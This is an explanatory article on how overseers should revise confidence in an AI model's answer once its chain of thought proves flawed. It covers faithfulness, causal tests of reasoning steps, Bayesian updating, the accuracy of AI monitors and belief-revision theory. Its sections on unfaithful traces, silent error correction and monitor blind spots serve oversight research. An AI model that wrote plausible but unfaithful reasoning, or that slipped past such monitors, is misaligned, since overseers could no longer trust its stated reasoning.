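# How overseers should update on an AI's conclusion after its stated reasoning is shown to be flawed

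## What is an overseer looking at when an AI's stated reasoning turns out to be flawed?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. An overseer is the person, institution or AI system that reviews a model's output and decides what to do with it. Overseers who read the reasoning sometimes find a flaw, such as a wrong number, a step that does not follow, or signs that the model reached its answer in some other way. The answer may still be right, so the overseer must decide whether to keep relying on it and how much to lower confidence in it.

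### Chains of thought, and why people read them

The written reasoning is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used "chain of thought" to mean a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. The prompt contained eight worked examples for the model to imitate. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. The example works out that two cans hold six balls and then adds five, whereas an ordinary example would give only the answer, 11. With the worked examples, the largest models solved more than twice as many problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, as they did with answer-only examples.

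It makes sense that writing out reasoning helps a model, given how it computes. A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token it runs once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. The lower layers can use a result from the upper layers only if the model writes it down and reads it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory, and argues that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through it. This applies to hard tasks. On easier ones, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, and could have answered without it.

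Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer, so it keeps steps that help the model reach a rewarded answer, whether or not they are true or describe what the model computed. Some developers also train on the steps themselves, which Korbak and colleagues warn could make the text a less faithful record.

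Overseers read these texts for different reasons. An engineer or a doctor may want to find where a calculation went wrong. A monitor, an AI model that reads another model's reasoning, may look for signs of intended misbehaviour so that someone can block the output or examine it more closely. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but noted that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

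### Unsound reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

A trace can have two kinds of defect. The first is a reasoning error, a step that asserts something false or does not follow from what came before. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) marked 237 physics solutions by AI models. They recorded the earliest step that committed to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. They did not count it as an error when a model tried an approach and dropped it, or made a plausible claim without a proof. Even with rules like these, reviewers differ about where an argument goes wrong. In the pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

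The other defect is unfaithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, a definition that most later work repeats. They contrasted faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and pointed out that an explanation can have either property without the other. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any readable account of a model's computation leaves something out.

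A made-up case shows how the two defects combine. A hospital asks a model for one dose of a drug for a child who weighs 44 pounds. The guideline is 15 mg per kilogram, rounded to the nearest 100 mg. At 2.2 pounds per kilogram, the child weighs 20 kg, so the right dose is 300 mg. The model answers 300 mg in every cell of the table.

| | Faithful account | Unfaithful account |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound argument** | The model writes "44 ÷ 2.2 = 20 kg; 20 × 15 = 300 mg" and works out the dose in this way. | The model writes the same line, but it copied 300 mg from an old note in the patient's file and would have given that figure at any weight. |
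| **Unsound argument** | The model writes "44 ÷ 2 = 22 kg; 22 × 15 = 330 mg; to the nearest 100, 300 mg" and works out the dose in this way. The rounding absorbs the slip. | The model writes "44 ÷ 2 = 22 kg; 20 × 15 = 300 mg". It worked with the right weight, which it never wrote down as the child's weight. |

The two traces in the top row are identical on the page. A pharmacist can check the arithmetic, but this won't show that the model copied an old note. For that, the overseer needs evidence about the model, such as what it answers when someone changes the note. The problem in the bottom right cell is easier to detect because the jump from 22 to 20 is visible. This cell is modeled on a real pattern that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, calls silent error correction. In the paper's example, a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds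 up the perimeter with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change.

Research papers define "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is also procedurally correct, which would make the bottom left cell unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts traces by both faithfulness and whether the final answer is correct. It found 185 traces with a right answer and an unfaithful account, and 189 with a wrong answer and a faithful one, so the answer's correctness is a poor guide to whether the account is faithful. But its annotators judged faithfulness largely from the text, and they attributed more than half of the unfaithful cases to breaks in the causal or logical continuity of the argument. Some of those may be accurate records of bad reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against this method, arguing that human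 judges end up measuring plausibility.

### Steps the argument needs and steps the model used

Researchers often ask whether a faulty step mattered, or was "load-bearing", a term that covers two separate properties. A step is logically needed if the written argument no longer supports the answer without it, and causally used if altering it would change the model's answer.

In the top right cell of the table, the argument for 300 mg logically needs the conversion from pounds to kilograms, but the model did not use it. The model took its answer from the old note and would have written 300 mg whatever the conversion gave. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) observes that although a model writes its reasoning before its answer, this order does not show that the reasoning produced the answer.

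A sentence in the trace can also influence the answer without logically supporting it. Suppose the trace opens with "This is a paediatric case." The calculation does not rely on that sentence, because the question already supplies the weight and the guideline, but without it the model might skip the calculation and give the standard adult dose. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found something close to this in real traces, although they measured the effect of one sentence on a later sentence, not on the final answer. In a problem about a runner's sprints, the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" from earlier in the trace affected that sentence, but removing an earlier statement of the same fact did not. People who tried to pick the influential sentence out of four were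 right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Because reading a trace is a weak guide, researchers edit it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, change one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue. In the dose example, this might mean changing 20 kg to 40 kg. The model could then follow the altered step and answer 600 mg, correct the figure, or ignore the change and answer 300 mg. Only the first outcome shows that the written step influenced the answer.

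An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have worked out the child's weight internally, so that the weight affected the answer even though the written line did not. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) raises this possibility as an objection to tests that only edit text. Alternatively, the model may have had two routes to 300 mg, the calculation and the old note, either of which was enough on its own. The paper also cautions that a model that changes its answer after an edit may simply be reacting to a transcript that no longer makes sense, which it was not doing when it first answered.

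A model can also use a step that contains an error without the error changing its answer. In the bottom left cell, the model used its figure for the child's weight, and a figure of 40 kg would have doubled the dose. But any weight between about 17 and 23 kg rounds to 300 mg, so using 22 kg instead of 20 kg did not change the dose. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step rather than the one most responsible for the answer, because judging causal importance would have added a second, less reliable judgement.

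### What a failed argument shows about its conclusion

An answer can be right even when the reasoning given for it is wrong. Concluding that the answer is wrong because the reasoning is wrong is what logicians call the argument from fallacy, or the bad reasons fallacy. Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of such errors, attributes the mistake to a false symmetry. A sound argument, one with true premises and valid steps, must have a true conclusion, so people assume that an unsound argument must have a false one. The bottom row of the table gives two invented examples of bad arguments for the correct dose. Real models can also reach the right answer despite flawed reasoning, by recalling a question they have seen before, by a lucky guess, or by an error whose effect cancels out. Of the 107 solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found an error, 24 ended in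 the right answer.

The entry allows some exceptions. Where one side carries the burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial, the jury should acquit if every argument for guilt fails. One can also reject a very implausible claim when its supporters offer no good argument for it. And if the failed argument was the only possible one, its failure counts against the conclusion. Hospitals could well adopt a rule like the one in criminal trials, that no dose leaves the pharmacy without a valid calculation. A pharmacist who sends back the 300 mg order under that rule commits no fallacy, but still doesn't know whether 300 mg is the wrong dose.

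It is a fallacy to conclude that the answer is false, but it is often correct to conclude that it is less likely to be true, because a model that makes conversion errors will give more wrong doses than one that doesn't. An overseer who accepted 300 mg because the calculation looked right, and who stays just as confident after learning it was wrong, makes the opposite mistake, because some of that confidence no longer has any basis. How much confidence the overseer should lose depends on what else supported the answer. A pharmacist who already knew that children of this size take about 300 mg should lose little. Someone who had only the trace may have little left to rely on beyond the model's general record on such questions.

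### Distrusting, keeping and re-deriving the answer

That leaves the overseer three things to do with the answer, and each carries its own commitments.

Distrusting the answer means no longer relying on it and treating the question as open, without believing that the answer is false. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, alongside belief and disbelief. Someone who suspends judgement is undecided between a claim and its negation, though they may still lean one way. An overseer who disbelieved the 300 mg answer would be committed to some other dose being right and would have grounds to correct a second doctor who had independently prescribed 300 mg, whereas distrusting the model's answer gives no such grounds. Friedman also separates suspension from having no belief. Someone who starts to consider a question, is interrupted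 and forgets about it has not suspended judgement. By the same standard, an overseer who flags a faulty trace and never returns to it has not taken a position on the answer.

An overseer who keeps the answer continues to rely on it, and so is committed to the claim that 300 mg is still supported without the faulty step. That support might be a corrected calculation, a second source, or a demonstration that the error could not have changed the rounded dose. Keeping the answer does not commit the overseer to the reasoning. The figure of 22 kg has to come out of the patient's file even if the dose stays, because the next drug may have a narrower margin and no rounding to absorb the error.

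Re-deriving means answering the same question again without relying on the faulty reasoning. The overseer has to accept in advance that the new answer may differ from the old one. Repeating the calculation until it yields 300 mg does not qualify. Asking the same model whether it is sure, with the old trace still in view, does not clearly qualify either, because the model can still read the wrong weight. Until the new result arrives, the overseer must still choose whether to keep or distrust the first answer, and that choice has consequences for a waiting patient because withholding a dose is also a treatment decision.

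## How much should one error in the reasoning lower confidence in the answer?

An error in a model's reasoning is evidence about its answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often reviewers find errors behind right answers and how often they find them behind wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two frequencies. In its odds form it is:

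odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Confidence of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 that the answer is right. Finding an error multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding an error if the answer is right divided by the probability of finding one if it is wrong. If a reviewer finds errors in the reasoning behind 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1/4, and an error lowers the odds from 3 to 1 to 3 to 4, or 43% confidence. If errors were equally common behind right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 1 and finding one should not change the reviewer's confidence.

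### A worked case with 237 physics solutions

Both frequencies come from physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues marked. The questions are from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The researchers kept physics questions that have one exact answer and need several steps of reasoning, and dropped ill-posed ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to the remaining 79 questions, giving 237 solutions with no planted errors. Physicists annotated 174 of them, two AI models separately debated where each of the 237 went wrong, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

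| | No error | At least one error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 83 | 83 |

Of these 237 solutions, 154 have the right answer, so an overseer should be 65% confident in an answer before reading any of the reasoning. Errors appear in 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%) and in all 83 with wrong ones. If the overseer then learns only that a solution contains an error somewhere, their confidence should fall to 22%, because 24 of the 107 solutions with errors have the right answer. This is a likelihood ratio of 0.156, which lowers the odds that the answer is right from about 1.86 to 0.29.

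A sound argument cannot end in a wrong answer, so a careful enough reviewer will find an error behind every wrong answer. For that reviewer, the likelihood ratio equals the share of right answers whose reasoning contains an error. If a reviewer misses some of the errors behind wrong answers, the ratio is higher than the share of right answers in which they find errors, so that share is the lowest the ratio can be.

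The new confidence also depends on how sure the overseer was before finding the error. With the same ratio, an overseer who had other grounds for being 95% sure of the answer should drop to 75%, and one who began at 50% should drop to 13%. These figures assume that right answers come with flawed reasoning as often in those cases as in the physics set, which may not be true for easier questions.

The 22% is also a rough estimate. With 107 flawed solutions, sampling error alone gives a range of about 16% to 31%, and the real range is wider because the three solutions to each question are not independent. The researchers also excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. On a four-option test, a model with a bad argument would still pick the right option about a quarter of the time by chance, so errors would accompany right answers more often, and each error would be weaker evidence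 that the answer is wrong.

### The kind of error matters

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors in reasoning that led to right answers by how they related to the conclusion. In eight cases, the model either abandoned the approach containing the error or corrected the error before it finished. In one of these, the model claimed that a matrix had rank one and worked out its true rank several steps later. Seven errors were false claims about side issues. For example, one model misdescribed the phase of a wave leaving a slab of material when the question asked only for the wave's amplitude. Another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer, such as a wrong factor that entered a calculation twice and cancelled out.

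Only two solutions had a substantive failure, meaning the argument for the answer did not work. One question was which property of a violin changes when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether it goes up or down. The model gave a reason for an amplitude to go down, but the property in question was a resonance frequency. The added mass lowers that too, so "down" was correct. The other question was how many values in a series lie below 14. The model treated two of them as equal when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

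Putting only the two substantive failures into the formula shows the direction of the effect but does not give a usable estimate. It leaves two right answers against 83 wrong ones, or 2/85 (about 2%), but the researchers sorted errors by role only where the answer was right. For wrong answers they recorded the first false step, which could be a side claim unrelated to the wrong result. If only 40 of the 83 first errors were substantive, the figure would be 2/42, or 5%. The sample is also tiny, and one more case among the right answers would raise 2/85 to 3/86, an increase of about half.

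The same gap in the data makes it hard to say how much a minor error should count. The first error was in a side claim in 7 of the 154 right solutions. If that was also true of about four of the 83 wrong ones, such errors would be about equally common in both groups, and an overseer who found one should stay at 65% confidence. If it was true of 20 of the wrong ones, confidence should fall to 7/27, or 26%. A model working on a problem beyond its ability may well make more mistakes of every kind, so an error in a side claim could still be evidence that the answer is wrong.

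Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, traced where errors lead in both right and wrong solutions to mathematics and science problems. They turned reasoning traces into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it builds on, and had an AI judge mark the wrong steps. In the three reasoning models they studied, 79.6% of wrong steps had no link to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. When a wrong step did feed into the answer, the answer was therefore wrong about 70% of the time.

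These are shares of steps, not solutions, so one long, confused trace can contribute dozens of steps. The links are also based on how the text reads, not on which steps the model causally used. An overseer also shouldn't assume that a correction is sound. Lee and colleagues found that when a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 84% of the corrections were right, compared with 64% of the statements they replaced.

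### When the report of an error may be mistaken

So far we have assumed that the error is real, but in practice an overseer often has only a report of one, from a colleague or a monitor, and that report can be wrong. Even in the physics study, the human annotators and the AI debate agreed in only 79% of the cases both had covered on whether the solution contained an error.

Yeadon and colleagues also had eight AI monitors read the solutions. The table shows how five of them performed without seeing the reference answer. Sensitivity is the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of clean ones that it passes. The last column applies Bayes' rule to those two rates, given that 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contain an error.

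| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4flash | 97% | 8% | 46% |
| qwen3-32b | 68% | 38% | 47% |
| grok-4.3 | 43% | 84% | 68% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| fable-5 | 73% | 96% | 94% |

At these rates, qwen3-32b flags about 72 of the flawed solutions and about 81 of the clean ones, so its flag barely raises the probability of an error, from 45% to 47%. The monitor deepseek-v4flash catches nearly every error only because it flags nearly every solution. By contrast, fable-5 flags about 78 flawed solutions and only five clean ones, so an overseer can be about 94% sure that a solution it flags contains an error.

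A flag from qwen3-32b lowers the chance that the answer is right only slightly, from 65% to 63%. After a flag, there is a 53% chance that the solution has no error, and in this dataset every solution without an error has a right answer. In the other 47% of cases the error is real, and the answer is right 22% of the time. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches errors as often when the answer is right as when it is wrong.

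That assumption fails for fable-5, which flagged about 83% of the wrong solutions but, judging by its overall sensitivity, only about a third of the right ones that contained an error. Only about one in six of its flags fell on a right answer, so a flag should lower confidence to about 17%. That is below the 22% warranted by knowing for certain that the solution contains an error. The monitor may be better at spotting errors that lead to wrong answers, or it may sometimes recognise a wrong answer directly. When fable-5 does not flag a solution, confidence should rise to about 91%.

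When errors are rare, many of a good monitor's flags can be false alarms. If fable-5 kept the same sensitivity and specificity on routine work where one solution in 20 contains an error, only about half of its flags would be correct.

Monitors are also worse at locating errors than at detecting them. Without the reference answer, the eight monitors on average both flagged a flawed solution and named its first false step only 26% of the time. Because the role of an error matters so much, an overseer should check the named step before deciding how serious the error is. If that step is correct, there may still be an error elsewhere.

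### Why other studies find other rates

The finding that 16% of correct answers had an error in their reasoning comes from three models, one set of questions and one definition of an error. Other researchers have reported rates from under 1% to 100%.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a second worked case. The model Nemotron 3 Super attempted each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition, 64 times, and a jury of four other AI models looked for defects in the 1,920 traces. The model was right 80% of the time. The jury found at least one defect in 505 of the 1,536 traces with right answers (33%) and in 372 of the 384 with wrong answers (97%), a likelihood ratio of 0.34. If the jury finds a defect, confidence in the answer should therefore fall from 80% to 58%. If it finds none, confidence should rise to 99%.

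A defect is weaker evidence here partly because the jury was reading long, raw working, which leaves far more room for mistakes that don't affect the answer. The AIME traces averaged about 150 steps, while the physics solutions were tidy write-ups, typically of ten or so steps.

Wang and colleagues also counted defects by severity. Traces with right answers had an average of 0.17 "fatal" defects, and those with wrong answers had 2.31, about 14 times as many. These averages cannot be used as probabilities in Bayes' rule, because one trace can have many fatal defects. The label "fatal" is also misleading, because jurors were told to apply it to any defect that teaches a false general rule or fact, whether or not it changes the answer. A one-off arithmetic mistake counted only as "major", even if it ruined the result. Wang and colleagues have not checked the severity labels against human judgement.

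Weaker models tend to have a higher share of right answers with flawed reasoning. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of right answers came with flawed reasoning. In the paper's illustrative example, a model calculates 15% of 80 as "80 × 0.2 = 12". It uses the wrong percentage, but a multiplication error brings it back to the right answer.

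Advani used AI judges to score each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and called a trace flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step is enough to make a four-step trace flawed, but not a ten-step one. On average, 58% of right answers had flawed traces. The paper does not report the share for wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio is unknown, but it must be at least 0.58 because the share for wrong answers cannot exceed 100%. An overseer who was 65% confident in an answer should therefore not drop below 52% on learning that one of these traces is flawed.

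Right answers come with flawed reasoning even more often when a complete proof is required. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites work by Mahdavi and colleagues on 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. When OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, gave the right final answer, its solution was fully correct only 12.5% of the time. For three other models of that period, the figure was zero. If every right answer comes with a flawed proof, finding a flaw is no evidence against the answer.

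Checks that look for one narrow type of mistake are at the low end. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) used a program to recompute the arithmetic shown in solutions to engineering problems. It flagged a slip in 0.6% of right answers from the best of eleven models and 23.2% of those from the worst. The worst model showed about three times as many calculations per answer as the best, so the program had more to check. The check is strict enough to flag 0.95300 where the correct figure is 0.95263.

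Most of these flags are real, since an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 they ruled on, but the arithmetic check misses many errors. In a separate set of 300 solutions, experts marked 178 wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer, and 175 of them were calculation slips. The arithmetic check and an AI judge together found only 36% of the wrong steps. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in solutions with right answers, the arithmetic check caught none of them. A low rate of flags therefore does not prove that the reasoning is sound.

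A solution can also be flawed without containing a false step. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replace the expected derivation with guessing, numerical search or a formula from memory. These shortcuts were more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. On the harder problems, between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers relied on a shortcut, depending on the model.

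In the published figures, GPT-5.5 was right 48% of the time overall and about 46% of the time when it took a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 42% of the time overall and 43% of the time when it took a shortcut. Learning that either model used a shortcut should therefore hardly change confidence in its answer. A shortcut should lower confidence in an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 44% of the time overall but about 26% of the time when it took one.

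Some of these shortcuts are good evidence for the answer. In one example, the task was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, searched nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper counts this as a shortcut because the model avoided the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer correct.

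The comparison may understate the effect of a shortcut on confidence, because the AI panel that detected shortcuts made mistakes. It found only 61% of those that experts had confirmed, and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. Random mistakes of this sort make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Errors turn up where someone looks

All of these rates depend on how hard the reviewers looked, because the same solution can pass one review and fail another. On 200 competition-mathematics solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 working alone caught 62.5% of them, while five open-weight models that compared their findings caught 77%.

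Reviewers may also check some answers more carefully than others. Yeadon and colleagues let their labellers see the reference answer, and acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss. If there were 48 errors behind right answers instead of the 24 found, an error should leave confidence at 48/131, or 37%, rather than 22%.

An error found in a quick skim can be stronger evidence against the answer than one found in a thorough review. Suppose a reviewer only skims the 237 physics solutions. The skim catches half of the errors in solutions with wrong answers, but only a quarter of those in solutions with right answers, because many of the latter are in side remarks and abandoned attempts. The reviewer would find errors in about 42 wrong solutions and six right ones, so confidence in an answer after finding an error should be about 13%. Finding no error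 in the skim should raise confidence only from 65% to 78%, whereas in this dataset every solution that passed the full review was right.

An overseer should use error rates from reviews about as thorough as their own. This is difficult when the answer itself prompted the search for errors. A pharmacist who approves familiar doses with little checking but reviews the reasoning behind surprising ones line by line will find more errors behind the surprising ones, even if the model reasons equally badly in both cases. The pharmacist should account for the surprise in the starting odds, then give the error only as much weight as it would have in a line-by-line check of any other dose.

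## What do theories of belief revision say about a conclusion that has lost its reason?

Error rates measure how often an answer with flawed reasoning is right. An overseer also needs to know whether they have a second reason for the answer that still stands, and which other beliefs should change along with it. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on those two questions since the 1970s, in a field called belief revision.

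*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) compares the two main approaches to revising beliefs. On the foundations approach, a rational agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, so it gives up the belief when it loses the last such reason. On the coherence approach, the agent keeps any belief that fits logically with its others, wherever that belief came from, and gives up as little as possible when new information arrives.

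### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a standard example of the foundations approach, the truth maintenance system. This program runs alongside a second program, the reasoner, which draws conclusions. The truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion and works out which ones to believe at the moment.

The record contains nodes and justifications. A node stands for a piece of information, such as "the child weighs 20 kg". A justification links an in-list and an out-list of nodes to a conclusion, which is also a node. The system labels a node IN, meaning believed, if it is the conclusion of a valid justification, and OUT otherwise. A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is IN and every node on its out-list is OUT. A claim and its negation can both be OUT, so OUT does not mean false.

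If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and its conclusion is a premise. An out-list allows the reasoner to assume something until contrary evidence turns up. Suppose a hospital keeps such a record for the 300 mg dose from the earlier example:

| | In-list | Out-list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J1** | – | The scale is faulty | The scale reading, 44 pounds, is correct |
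| **J2** | The scale reading is correct | – | The child weighs 20 kg |
| **J3** | – | – | The guideline is 15 mg per kg |
| **J4** | The child weighs 20 kg; the guideline is 15 mg per kg | – | The dose is 300 mg |
| **J5** | – | – | The dose in the old note, 300 mg, is right |
| **J6** | The dose in the old note is right | – | The dose is 300 mg |

At first nothing supports "the scale is faulty", so that node is OUT and all the others are IN. Then a technician reports that the scale is faulty, and the reasoner adds this as a premise. J1 now has a believed node on its out-list, so it fails and the scale reading goes OUT. That makes J2 fail, then J4. The dose stays IN because J6 still supports it. If the reasoner had entered the scale reading as an ordinary premise, it would have deleted that premise, with the same result.

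The pharmacist then learns that the doctor who wrote the old note calculated the dose from the same scale reading. The reasoner replaces J5 with a justification that has the scale reading and the guideline on its in-list. Because the reading is OUT, the note also goes OUT and J6 fails. The dose now has no valid justification, so it goes OUT, although nobody has shown that 300 mg is wrong.

Doyle's system requires a non-circular argument for every IN node, one that starts from premises or assumptions and reaches the node without relying on it. So nobody can restore the dose by inferring from 300 mg, at 15 mg per kg, that the child weighs 20 kg, and then using J4 to get 300 mg from that weight. If the weight and the dose were both IN, each would make the other's justification valid, but they support only each other, so both stay OUT.

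The system does not check whether a justification is sound. It would record a step from "44 ÷ 2" to "20 kg" if the reasoner supplied one. The overseer has to find the flaw. If a step asserts something false, its node should go OUT. If a step does not follow, the overseer should delete its justification. In both cases the system then finds everything else that relied on the step, such as the dose of a second drug.

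### Listing the assumptions behind a conclusion

In Doyle's system, someone has to trace a conclusion's justifications back one by one to find the assumptions it ultimately depends on. The program in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) works these out in advance and stores them in each node's label, which lists the sets of assumptions, called environments, from which the node follows. In one of the paper's examples, the statement w = 1 has the label {A, B}, {C}, {E}, so it holds if A and B are both true, or if C is, or if E is.

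The program keeps each label sound (every environment listed is enough to derive the node), consistent (no environment leads to a contradiction), complete (the label covers every way of deriving the node from the recorded justifications) and minimal (no environment contains another).

At the start of the hospital example, the dose has the label {scale, guideline}, {note}. If the scale fails at that point, the label loses the first environment, but the second still supports the dose. Now suppose the pharmacist learns where the note's figure came from while the scale still seems to be working. Then {note} is replaced by {scale, guideline}, which is already in the label, so only one environment remains. The dose still has two justifications, but the label shows that a faulty scale would defeat both. As far as the record goes, a conclusion logically requires any assumption that appears in every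 environment, and it can survive the failure of any other single assumption.

Labels also limit the effect of a contradiction. If a second scale shows 15 kg, the program records that the two scales cannot both be right. It stops using conclusions that depend on both, and keeps those that depend on only one. De Kleer developed the idea while working on programs such as LOCAL, which looked for faults in electronic circuits. LOCAL assumed that each component worked and predicted what the circuit should do. When a measurement conflicted with a prediction, LOCAL narrowed the fault to the components that the prediction depended on. The drawback of labels is the number of possible environments, which can reach 2ⁿ for n assumptions, or more than a million for 20.

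### Changing beliefs without a record of reasons

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the leading coherence theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory in the field. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its members. A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds a sentence while removing whatever contradicts it.

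Contraction is the operation closest to losing a reason. Deleting one sentence is rarely enough, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. AGM contraction starts with the largest subsets of the belief set that do not imply the unwanted sentence. A selection function picks the best of these, and the new belief set contains only the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share.

The choice can follow an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the person should be to give them up. Doyle illustrates it with an example from Gärdenfors. Someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. They then give up the belief that it is raining. Whether they should still believe in the hat depends on which of two other beliefs is more entrenched:

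- "It is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat", which amounts to "if it isn't raining, he is wearing it anyway".
- "It is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat", which amounts to "if it isn't raining, he isn't wearing it".

The hat stays if the first is more entrenched and goes if the second is. An overseer who gives up the belief that a model's reasoning is sound faces the same choice between "if the reasoning is unsound, the answer is right anyway" and "if the reasoning is unsound, the answer is wrong". AGM can therefore represent a conclusion's dependence on a reason, but only if someone has already built that dependence into the ordering. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on where the ordering comes from, and that its operations are intractable in the worst case. For an overseer, the error rates in the previous section are one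 possible source of the ordering.

The most disputed part of AGM is the recovery postulate. It requires that if someone removes a belief and then adds it back, they regain everything they believed before:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Here K is the original belief set, K ÷ p is what remains after contraction by p, and + p adds p again. The postulate is meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs, and it is sometimes plausible. A person who stops believing they have a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it there, seems to regain their original beliefs.

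The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery now requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for this is the novel.

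This happens because a belief set contains every logical consequence of its members. A reader who believes that Cleopatra had a son also believes that if she had a child, she had a son. Under recovery, the reader must keep that conditional when giving up the belief that she had a child, although it too came from the novel. If the reader later comes to believe again that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son.

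The same thing could go wrong with a model's summary of a child's medical file. Suppose the summary lists a penicillin allergy, but the overseer finds that the model took this from another patient's notes and stops believing that the child has any drug allergy. If a parent then says that the child does have some drug allergy, recovery would restore the belief that it is to penicillin, even though the only evidence for that came from the other patient's notes.

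Theorists have found it hard to remove recovery from AGM. One apparently weaker rule allows a belief to be removed only if it helped to imply the unwanted sentence, but for belief sets that rule entails recovery. Another operation, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other.

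A different remedy is to apply the theory to belief bases, which Sven Ove Hansson and others studied. A belief base contains only the beliefs a person holds independently. Everything else is derived, and a derived belief is dropped when the basic beliefs no longer imply it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob have identical belief sets, and both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

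Belief bases recover part of what Doyle's system records. Their kernels, the minimal sets of basic beliefs that imply a conclusion, serve much the same purpose as de Kleer's environments. But belief bases support every logical consequence of their beliefs, including those nobody has worked out, whereas a truth maintenance system uses only recorded inferences. If the pharmacist's remaining basic beliefs imply 300 mg in a way that neither the model nor the pharmacist has noticed, the belief base still supports that dose, but Doyle's system drops it.

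### When people have forgotten their reasons

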